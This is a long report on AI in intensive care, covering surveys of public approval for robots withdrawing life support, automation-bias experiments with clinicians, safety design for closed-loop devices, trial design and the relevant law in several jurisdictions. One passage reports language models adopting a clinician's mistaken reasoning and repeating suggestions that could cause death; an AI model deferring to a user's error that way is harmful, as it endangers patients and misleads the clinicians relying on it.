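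| Experiment | People | Human advantage when life support stops | Human advantage when it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: one doctor, English speakers | 628 | 0.76 points | Not significant |
| 1b: one doctor, Czech speakers | 301 | 0.52 | Not significant |
| 2a: two humans against teams with AI, Finnish speakers | 285 | 0.57 | Not tested |
| 2b: the same, English speakers | 401 | 0.77 | Not tested |
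| 3: trend from an all-AI team to an all-human team | 1,154 | 0.63 | None |
| 5: highly competent doctors only | 1,089 in all | 0.15, not significant | 0.47 |

People in the first two experiments generally approved of stopping more than continuing, so the robot received less approval than a human doctor for the choice they preferred. The effect was modest. In Study 1a, whether the doctor was human or a robot accounted for only about 2% of the variation in approval. A lower score means only that people approved less, not that they thought the robot had acted wrongly.

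Studies 2 and 3 are evidence against the view that having a human make the final decision solves the problem. In both, a doctor or an AI system recommended turning off the ventilator, and a second doctor or a robot reviewed the recommendation and decided. Approval was highest when both were human and lowest when neither was. An AI adviser lowered approval even when a human made the final decision. In Study 3, each participant also judged the opposite outcome, and the make-up of the team made no difference when the ventilator stayed on. These results may not apply to software that only gives a doctor a forecast, because the AI in these stories explicitly recommended withdrawal.

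### When the patient asks

Andy could not speak, and the story leaves out what he would have wanted and what his family thought. Study 4 gave 830 people a story about an elderly, terminally ill patient who was conscious, felt as if he was suffocating, and repeatedly asked for help to die. The doctor or robot never started the respirator, removed it, gave him pain relief that also caused his death, or sedated him so deeply that he died.

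People again preferred the human, by 0.43 points on average. The gap was not statistically significant only for removing the respirator (0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70). According to the paper's abstract, the gap also disappeared for a lethal injection, but in the results there is a significant gap for the fatal sedation.

The data are too weak to conclude that people accept a robot that withdraws life support if the patient asks for it. The interval is wide enough to include the 0.52 points found in the Czech sample, and the main analysis did not find that the gap differed significantly between the four kinds of treatment. Laakasuo and colleagues also dropped one of the six statements after it produced odd results, so the figures above use the other five. A patient's request may well matter, but the experiment also changed the illness and the patient's consciousness,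 so it cannot show how much.

### Competence and explanation

Doubts about a robot's competence do not seem to fully explain why people approve less when it decides to stop life support. Study 5 described the human or robot doctor either as precise and praised by colleagues, or as making constant mistakes. When both were highly competent, people approved of their decisions to stop life support about equally. But approval of their decisions to continue it now differed by 0.47 points, where earlier experiments had found no gap. If competence were the whole explanation, describing the robot as excellent should have closed the first gap without opening the second.

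Laakasuo and colleagues discuss the idea that people want an unreliable doctor to be cautious, because a patient whose ventilator stays on can still wake up. This idea fits the earlier results and might also explain why a robot known for its precision lost approval for keeping Andy on the ventilator when it had forecast that he would not wake. It does not explain why people were more forgiving of an equally precise human who did the same.

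In Study 6, all 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that turned off life support. For some, the AI used an easily explained method, such as a decision tree. For others, it used a method that was not easily explained, such as a deep neural network. The stated accuracy of its past predictions ranged from 77% to 97%. An easily explained method raised approval by 0.21 points, the same effect as about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy.

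This gives some support to Prince and colleagues' suggestion that people will trade explanation for accuracy. But the AI explained how its method worked, which is different from telling Andy's family why his treatment should end. The study also had no human doctor for comparison, so it cannot show that poor explanations cause the gap between humans and machines. Laakasuo and colleagues describe all eight experiments as exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

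### A robot that overrides a refusal

An earlier set of studies by some of the same researchers gives more consistent results. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with a total of 2,150 people. In the scenario, a doctor orders a nurse, human or robot, to make sure that a patient takes a medicine that would help but is not strictly necessary. The patient refuses, and the nurse either forces the patient to take it or respects the refusal.

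In the first experiment, people rated the robot 0.97 points lower than the human for using force, but the ratings did not differ significantly when the nurse respected the refusal. The later experiments found the same pattern whether the nurse was competent or not, whether the patient lived or died the next day, and whether the doctor giving the order was a person or an AI. People approved most of a robot that disobeyed an AI doctor to respect the patient's wishes. Competence removed the difference in ratings for stopping life support, but not for using force.

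Laakasuo and colleagues' 2025 paper suggests that people may see withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient as another violation of autonomy, which they tolerate less from a robot. The comparison is strained because the patient in the medication story has said no, while Andy has said nothing. Keeping him on a ventilator for five years without his consent could violate his autonomy just as much.

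The researchers also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, after reading them the version in which the robot uses force. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said a human could at least be asked for reasons or check with the doctor what the order meant. One 85-year-old man said he would rather trust another person, "who's a mammal like me".

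Two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible, but they were adamant that it was not the robot. When they imagined a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible. This fits the idea that giving a task to a machine moves responsibility to people further from the bedside, though residents' opinions don't establish who is really to blame.

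### What intensive care staff think

Clinicians who work with these decisions seem to prefer the second view. In September 2025, Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues surveyed 38 people who work in neurocritical care, mostly in neurology, for *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*. Of these, 65% thought AI could help in discussions about withdrawing life support and the goals of care. The most common benefit they named was less variation between decisions (58%), followed by a more accurate prognosis (45%) and less human bias (42%).

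Worries were more common than hopes among the staff surveyed. Over-reliance on AI concerned 87%, errors in existing data 76%, and mistrust from families 58%. In their written answers, they raised communication most often and stressed that AI should support these decisions without determining them. The sample is tiny, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. Staff also have an interest in keeping their own authority, although that does not make their fear of over-reliance mistaken.

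### What disapproval can prove

Public disapproval matters to a hospital whatever its cause. A family that distrusts the source of a recommendation may reject good advice, or wonder for years whether a program killed their mother. The results for AI advisers suggest this could happen even if a doctor made the final decision, so a hospital should not use such software quietly and hope the doctor's involvement will prevent distrust.

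People's disapproval of leaving the decision to a machine does not show that doing so is wrong. Many doctors find withdrawing treatment worse than withholding it, and Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that this is only a bias. A preference for human decisions could be a bias too. If people disapprove because they think robots are incompetent, good trials could change their minds. But some may think no machine has the standing to end a human life. Better accuracy would not answer that objection, and the experiments cannot show whether it is right. Nor would the question be settled if studies found that most people were happy for robots to withdraw treatment, since they might be happy for bad reasons.

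The participants were also judging Andy as a stranger in a short story, not as a relative, and they never had to meet his family. Many came from an online recruitment site, and some of the Czech participants came from science-fiction conventions and fan groups. The participants rated whether a decision was right, not who they would want to make it if they were in the coma.

That last question deserves more weight than general approval, because people have a claim to choose who decides for them. If the woman with pneumonia had said that no machine should have any part in ending her treatment, her daughter could reasonably insist that her wish be followed, even if the software was accurate and most of the public trusted it.

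## What supervision and testing would make such a system safe?

Most proposals for using software in these decisions leave the last step to a clinician. That protects the woman with pneumonia only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong, and people who use a machine that is usually reliable tend to stop checking it. This tendency is called automation bias, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces research on it to aviation.

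In a 2023 experiment published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and advice from a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Later experiments have tested doctors with more realistic tasks and newer software.

### Do doctors catch bad advice?

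*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to real intensive care. In it, 38 intensive care doctors did a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system, and said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give that dose automatically. Two of the six recommendations were dangerously high or low. Doctors said they would stop 83% of these unsafe doses, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included.

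The conditions made unsafe advice easier to catch, though. The doctors had no time pressure, they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors and showed that they looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more often at its explanations or the patient's chart. A researcher playing the nurse then argued for the unsafe dose and talked two junior doctors out of stopping it.

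Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses, perhaps because they preferred a different dose. If a real system made 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them unsafe, doctors would at the same rates stop about 8 of the 10 and 287 of the other 990. Only about one stop in 36 would prevent an unsafe dose, and doctors would find it hard to keep stopping the system when doing so rarely made a difference.

Less obvious errors seem much harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A mistaken forecast of death would probably be this kind of error.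 A huge overdose looks wrong at once, but there may be no sign at the bedside that a patient given a 5% chance of recovery should have been given 20%.

Training does not reliably stop doctors from following an AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound suggestions worked equally well in both groups, the planted errors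 lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points.

However, doctors can sometimes choose better treatments than a poor model recommends. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical care doctors chose treatments for difficult cases from options that five specialists had already rated. Without advice, the doctors picked a top-rated option 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from a model, they did so 56.3% of the time, although the gain was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the model, they would have picked a top-rated option only 31.8% of the time.

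When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a treatment that was close to the recommended one but often better. One participant spent longer thinking about the patient because it felt as though "someone else was watching over me". But the doctors also showed some automation bias. They chose the model's exact plan 27% of the time, compared with 8% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was bad.

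### What wears a human check down

Intensive care staff already respond to a stream of alarms. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which large numbers of recommendations caused alert fatigue, and clinicians accepted far fewer of them. This is the opposite of automation bias but no safer, because staff who dismiss every warning will miss the important ones. Software could withhold advice when its confidence is low. The paper predicts that this would relieve experts more than beginners, who would still face the decision and would also have to work out why the software had not advised them.

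Time pressure may make the mistakes caused by wrong AI advice larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above a threshold. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a wrong one. The 7% rate was about the same under time pressure but the errors were larger, though there were too few cases for a formal test.

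A hospital also cannot assume that doctors will learn from experience when a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 doctors treat 60 imaginary patients, half of whom an AI system had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the doctors saw each result immediately, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated it as more effective in the first group. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it.

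In the experiment, each doctor could have discovered the mistake by comparing the two groups. Mistakes would be even harder to discover in a tool that advised on withdrawing life support, because its predictions of death can be self-fulfilling.

Loss of skill is the least studied of these problems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found few discussions of it and no systematic prospective evaluation. It cites interviews in intensive care about staff being "out of the loop", meaning that they have not followed the automation closely enough to notice or respond to an error. In ACTiVE the automated mode ran almost all the time, so staff on such a unit might rarely adjust a ventilator by hand. They would need regular practice to take over in an emergency.

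In *Perceptions on artificial intelligence among anaesthesia and intensive care professionals*, an international survey, 81% of respondents feared that people would accept AI recommendations without reflection, and 71% thought that AI could impair learning in future generations. Critical care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* described checking the monitor and reassessing the patient before acting on AI advice. This is good practice, but interviews can't establish how often nurses manage to do it on a busy shift.

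### Checks that hold up better

One common proposal is to have clinicians record their own view before they see the machine's, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders was not significant, and neither order clearly beat the AI on its own. The trial included no planted errors in the AI's advice, so it could not measure how well either order protected against them.

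In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions, look at a model's answers and sources, then answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Writing down an answer first did not protect doctors from a convincing citation, but it did leave a record that a reviewer could use to see who had changed their mind.

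It can also help to make people consider why advice might be wrong before they act on it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which this reduced reliance on bad advice, although participants found it frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three measures of this type failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry.

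*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more promising result. In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training could consult advice from ChatGPT that was wrong in half of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than the other. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped, and the traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

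The same problem affects second readers. In the simulation, doctors failed to stop 17% of unsafe recommendations. If two doctors each missed 17% and their errors were independent, both would miss about 3% of the unsafe recommendations (0.17 × 0.17). But a second doctor who has read the first doctor's note, or the same persuasive forecast, is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

AI systems are also swayed by a doctor's opinion when they see it first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model configurations a clinician's mistaken reasoning. On average, the models repeated 32% of the suggestions that expert raters thought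 could cause death. Keeping only the suggestions that a model made in more than half of its repeated runs cut this to 5%. A second reader, human or machine, should therefore form an opinion before seeing the first reader's.

Hospitals could also use drills to prepare staff for errors by the AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, and a pause whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. Such drills would also let a hospital measure how many errors its staff catch.

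### Matching the check to the decision

If staff had to approve every action, alert fatigue would make their approval worthless. The strictest checks are better saved for actions that staff have time to think about and cannot undo. The table applies this to decisions from the woman's stay and from a shortage.

| Decision | Can staff undo it? | Time available | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen setting on the ventilator | Usually, within minutes | Seconds to minutes | The device acts within limits and staff review the changes later |
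| Dose of a blood-pressure drug | Often, but a large error can do lasting harm | Minutes | The device makes small changes with a nurse close by |
| Removing the breathing tube after a successful breathing test | Yes, but putting it back is risky | Hours | A clinician approves it first |
| Who gets the last ventilator | Often not, for the patient who goes without | Minutes to hours | A clinician who is treating neither patient applies a published rule |
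| Withdrawing life support | No | Usually hours to days | Consent, a named clinician, a delay and a second opinion |

Waiting for approval to change a ventilator setting could do more harm than an occasional mistake. If the woman's oxygen level falls at 3 am, the device should raise the oxygen at once and let the nurse review the change afterwards. But a series of reversible changes can add up to something serious, so staff need to review the trend as well as the latest setting.

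The safeguards for withdrawing life support work best in a fixed order. The treating doctor, whose name goes on the decision, first records the woman's prognosis and what is known of her wishes. A second doctor from another team examines her and does the same without seeing the first doctor's note. They open the software's forecast only after both notes are written. A doctor who then changes their opinion has to write down which fact about the patient changed it. If the two doctors still disagree, treatment continues while they look for the reason.

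The patient's daughter then needs time to hear the reasoning, challenge it and, where the law requires it, consent. The delay also lets sedatives wear off and late test results arrive. It should have an end date, because a patient who would have refused treatment is receiving it in the meantime. Staff should treat the patient's pain and breathlessness throughout. For someone who is clearly dying in distress, even a few hours may be too long.

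### When a part fails

Any closed-loop system can lose a sensor. Suppose the tube that samples the woman's breath comes loose and her carbon dioxide reading drops from 40 mmHg to 0. A badly designed control rule would reduce her ventilation, as if she were getting far too much air, just when nobody could measure the result. A safer device would check whether the reading was plausible and, if it wasn't, return to settings staff had chosen in advance and sound an alarm. The alarm would have to be urgent, because the same reading could mean the breathing tube itself had slipped out.

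The right fallback when a system fails depends on the treatment. A pump delivering noradrenaline should carry on at its last safe rate, because stopping suddenly could kill the patient. If an opioid pump can no longer monitor the breathing of a patient who is not on a ventilator, it should give no extra doses until a nurse arrives. Software that advises on withdrawing life support should do nothing, so that life support continues. A ventilator's control rule should run inside the ventilator, so that a network failure cuts off the remote display but not the treatment.

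Hard limits protect the patient when the sensors work but the software is wrong. The pump needs a limit on each change in dose, a maximum dose, and a limit on how far the dose can move from the last one a person reviewed. A limit on each change is not enough by itself. If a pump raised the dose by 5% every ten minutes, no single step would look alarming, but after three hours the dose would be 2.4 times the starting dose (1.05¹⁸). A separate, simpler program should enforce these limits, and the software that chooses the dose should not be able to change them.

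Staff must also be able to take over with one obvious control that works without a network or a password. The screen should then show the current settings and what the device has changed over the past few hours, because the nurse taking over did not choose those settings and may not understand them.

### Standards for devices and for language models

IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for medical devices with closed-loop control, covers how the controlled reading should respond and what the device does when it can no longer control that reading safely. For example, if staff set a carbon dioxide target of 40 mmHg for a patient whose level is 50, the reading might fall to 34, overshooting by 6, then rise and settle at 41 after 20 minutes, leaving an error of 1. In a patient with a brain injury, the overshoot may matter most because low carbon dioxide narrows the arteries that supply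 the brain.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the same class of devices recommends that manufacturers analyse hazards, test how the controller performs and study how clinicians use it. But both documents assume that somebody has already chosen a target and that a sensor can measure how far the patient is from it, and neither assumption holds for a decision about whether to keep someone alive.

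Language models need other tests, because their output is text. Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, offer a checklist for judging advice written for clinicians. It has 21 items in six domains:

- Integration: does the advice combine clear goals, evidence and this patient's situation?
- Mastery: is the reasoning sound, ethical and open about uncertainty?
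- Precision: is the content accurate, current, specific and unbiased?
- Applicability: can staff carry out the advice in this unit?
- Comprehensiveness: does it cover the whole case, including harms and the patient's values?
- Timeliness: does it put urgent actions first?

A panel of 42 people, 25 of them from Taiwan, voted on 24 candidate items and kept those that at least 70% considered necessary. They voted unanimously to keep accuracy. Patient-centred care was also kept, but it was among the items with the least support, and no patients or relatives took part.

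The panel dropped an item on alternative options, which only 64% thought necessary. Yeh and colleagues explain that it overlapped with other items. But the item matters for decisions about life support, because a time-limited trial is often the alternative to both stopping and continuing indefinitely. A hospital that used the checklist for such decisions should put the item back.

The vote showed that experts consider the items relevant. Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to patient outcomes, and a program could score highly for a clear, well-reasoned recommendation to withdraw treatment from someone who would have recovered.

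### A sequence of tests

de Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, found that only a limited number of AI systems for intensive care had improved outcomes that matter to patients. A safer route to the bedside would have five stages, and a system would have to pass each one before it could affect patients more directly.

The first stage is simulation. A closed-loop device is tested on simulated patients who deteriorate, respond unusually to drugs or lose a sensor. A system that gives advice is tested with real staff, who face planted errors as well as the interruptions and time pressure that Festor and colleagues left out. The Amsterdam system has not yet completed this stage, because Thoral and colleagues did not test how doctors decide when they can see its percentages.

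The next stage is silent running, in which the software makes predictions about real patients but staff cannot see the predictions. Suppose a withdrawal tool would have advised stopping treatment for 100 patients. Suppose also that doctors independently stopped it for 80 of them, and that 4 of the other 20 recovered to a life they found acceptable. The tool would have been wrong about at least 4 of the 100 patients, and the true number could be higher because nobody knows how many of the 80 would have recovered if treatment had continued.

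Silent running cannot show how staff respond to the advice. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened outcomes once hospitals used it. Similarly, the sepsis experiment used a model whose policy scored better than doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. The third stage is therefore supervised use in a few units, where staff record their own view before seeing the advice and an independent group reviews every serious disagreement.

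The fourth stage is a randomised trial. ACTiVE, which randomised individual patients, is a good model for testing a ventilator mode, but software that advises doctors is harder to test this way. A doctor who sees the software's forecasts for some patients may start to think differently about the rest, so it is better to randomise whole units.

That makes the trial much larger. Suppose 30% of patients now receive treatment that conflicts with their wishes, and researchers want to detect a fall to 20%. Randomising individual patients would take about 293 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Patients in the same unit tend to receive similar care, so each one adds less information. With 50 patients per unit and a typical degree of similarity (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the number grows by a factor of 3.45:

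1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

The trial would then need about 1,010 patients, or 21 units, in each group.

### What a withdrawal tool would have to show

Survival cannot be the main outcome of that trial. A tool that never advised stopping life support might have the most survivors, even if many of the extra survivors were in a condition they had said they would not accept. The number of days in intensive care would also be a poor main outcome, because a tool that always advised stopping would have the fewest.

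A better measure is whether each patient received the treatment they would have wanted, given an accurate prognosis. Reviewers could judge this from advance directives, the patient's earlier statements and interviews with relatives. They would not know whether the tool had been used or, to avoid hindsight bias, whether the patient had lived. Survivors who regained capacity could also say whether they agreed with their treatment, although they are not a representative sample of everyone treated.

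The trial should count wrongful withdrawals separately from unwanted treatment, and the researchers should decide beforehand how many extra wrongful withdrawals would be too many. Even a large trial could miss a small increase, because detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 patients in each group, and more if the trial randomised whole units instead of individual patients.

Patients' distress before death and relatives' grief months later would be useful secondary outcomes. Neither is enough alone, because a confident but mistaken forecast might comfort a family.

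The last stage is monitoring after the trial, which should compare errors between patient groups as well as overall. A closed-loop ventilator may need separate checks for people with darker skin, because finger sensors can overestimate their oxygen levels and the device could then give them too little oxygen. For a withdrawal tool, reviewers should check whether it advises stopping earlier for older or disabled patients than for others with the same prognosis and wishes. Problems are hard to detect in small groups. If reviewers found no wrongful withdrawals among 30 patients in one group, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, so hospitals would have to pool their records.

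## Who is legally responsible when a machine decides?

A withdrawal tool that passed every test would still have no legal authority to turn off the woman's ventilator. That authority is separate from a regulator's permission to sell the software, the right to order an opioid, and the duty to compensate someone who is hurt. A company may have permission to sell a pump that adjusts fentanyl, but someone with prescribing authority must still order the drug. De Lazzaro and colleagues write that AI has no legal autonomy, and that responsibility depends on how closely people supervise the software, what its makers intend it to do, and which country's law applies.

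### Who may withdraw life support

Suppose the woman cannot communicate and has no advance directive, husband or legal guardian. Under the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, her attending physician and her daughter may decide together to withdraw life support. They must follow what she would have wanted, if they know it. If she had no available relatives, her physician would need the agreement of a second physician who was not treating her or who represented the hospital's ethics committee.

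Ontario's Health Care Consent Act requires consent to treatment. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013) that removing a ventilator can count as treatment under the Act, so the doctors need the daughter's consent even if they think ventilation is pointless. The judgment interprets Ontario's statute, and other provinces have different laws, although Prince and colleagues describe the ruling as the position in Canada. An Ontario court held in 2019 that doctors did not need consent to withhold resuscitation, so Ontario law treats stopping life support differently from not starting it.

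In England, being a patient's daughter does not in itself give someone the power to consent to or refuse treatment on her mother's behalf. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the decision must be in the mother's best interests, taking into account her past wishes, feelings and values, and doctors must consult the family where practicable. The UK Supreme Court held in *An NHS Trust v Y* (2018) that doctors and relatives need not go to court if they agree. They should go to court if they disagree or the decision is finely balanced.

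The three systems differ most when the doctors want to stop and the daughter wants to continue.

| | Texas | Ontario | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who resolves the dispute | The hospital's ethics or medical committee | The independent Consent and Capacity Board | The Court of Protection |
| Main test | Whether the treatment is medically inappropriate | Her earlier wishes or, if none apply, her best interests | Her best interests |
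| If the decision goes against the daughter | The hospital must look for another provider for 25 days | She can appeal to a court | She can seek permission to appeal |

In Texas, the attending physician may not sit on the committee for that case. The daughter must get at least seven days' notice of the meeting and may attend all but the deliberations. If the committee sides with the doctor, life support continues for 25 days while staff try to transfer her mother. The process therefore takes at least 32 days from the first notice, unless the daughter agrees to an earlier meeting. A court can extend the 25 days only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. The hospital may not withdraw pain relief at any point.

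Software cannot fill any of these roles. The Texas Legislature defines a physician as someone with a state licence or a military commission. The daughter is also entitled to the committee members' names and titles, which implies that they are people. In Ontario, a surrogate must be mentally capable, available and willing to decide, and normally at least 16. In England, the Act protects a "person" who reasonably believes that an act is in the patient's best interests.

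Software could still supply evidence, within limits. The Texas committee is not allowed to make any judgement about quality of life, so a tool that counted expected disability against a patient could lead it to break the law. A preference predictor raises a harder problem, because Texas requires knowledge of what the patient would want and Ontario gives priority to wishes the patient expressed while capable, and a statistical guess is neither. An English court could probably consider a prediction along with other evidence, but no court in Texas, Ontario or England appears to have ruled on one.

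The man who wanted a program to end his ventilation could not appoint it as his surrogate. He might be able to make its forecast a condition in his directive, for example by refusing ventilation if the program put his chance of recovery below 5%. A doctor would then have to check that the condition was met and that the directive still applied. Once people have lawfully decided to withdraw treatment, a ventilator could perhaps carry out the withdrawal on a doctor's order, though that too seems to be untested in court.

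### When US law lets software advise or act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on January 29, sets out the four conditions a program must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments.
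- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently.

A closed-loop pump fails the first condition because it reads signals from the patient. A sepsis alarm fails the third and fourth because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. A program is also a device if it predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide an immediate escalation of care. But the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if a professional reviews the estimate during planning.

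The Amsterdam system, which forecasts how colleagues would decide about life support, does not use data from patient monitors, offers several options and gives its users days to think. If it also came with a good enough explanation of its data and limits, it might escape device regulation in the United States, even though an alarm that prompts a nurse to check for sepsis does not.

The exemption does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device, and the government can remove the exemption from software likely to have serious health consequences. Nobody appears to have tested either limit on a tool for withdrawing life support.

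The guidance also gives leeway to software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge this. A program that recommended only withdrawing life support would seldom qualify, since a time-limited trial is often a reasonable alternative. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". The term presumably covers a choice made within ten minutes about who gets the last ventilator, but not a decision that a family discusses for three days.

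Software that gives treatment recommendations directly to patients or caregivers counts as a medical device, so a predictor that advised the daughter could need FDA review even if the same program for doctors did not. The FDA decides only whether a company may sell the product, while states decide who may practise medicine. Since September 2025, Texas law has let practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they stay within their licence, review the output and tell patients that they are using AI.

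### The European rules and their new dates

EU device rules put closed-loop treatment systems in class III, the highest-risk class, so an independent body must assess them before sale. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Makers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. Hospitals must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to competent staff.

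*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI in medical devices that need independent assessment, the date is August 2, 2028.

A device maker that sells at least one unit before the high-risk duties begin can also keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A pump launched in 2027 could therefore be on sale in 2032 without having met these duties, although the device rules would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which may affect some public hospitals.

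The regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine what counts as high-risk. Software intended only for convenience, automation or better performance does not have a safety function. But a component also counts if its failure would endanger someone's health, which should cover software that sets an opioid dose. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a ventilator that follows only rules written by people may fall outside it, though the ventilator could still be a class III device.

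More changes are possible. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that makers need not meet the same requirement twice. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. The regulation adopted in July 2026 made that move only for machinery.

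### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for health data and require either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. An unconscious patient cannot consent, so ending her life support by software alone would require either her earlier consent or specific legislation.

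A doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid the EU rule on automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to decide. Similar reasoning could apply to a hospital where doctors nearly always signed what a program recommended, but the court has not ruled on a medical case. It is unclear whether each change to a ventilator setting is a separate decision. The decision is probably the doctor's choice of the ventilator's mode and limits.

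The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules are generally looser but keep tight limits on decisions that use health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a routine signature may not be enough.

### Tools that discriminate

In the United States, a 2024 federal rule bars hospitals that receive federal health funding from using decision tools to discriminate based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule covers paper scores as well as AI. Since May 1, 2025, these hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

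SOFA, the organ-failure score used in pandemic triage, disadvantaged Black patients. Race is not one of its inputs, so the duty to look for tools that use such inputs does not clearly cover it, though the general ban on discrimination might. Hermsen and colleagues' version adds age, which would bring it within the duty, but the law allows some uses of age that a programme needs to work.

A separate federal rule, also from 2024, forbids limiting treatment because of a belief that life with a disability is worth less. A tool that advises on withdrawing life support could reproduce the effects of such a belief if it was trained on doctors' choices, even if the belief is never explicit. A narrower provision in Texas law stops an ethics committee from considering a disability the patient had before admission unless the disability is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate.

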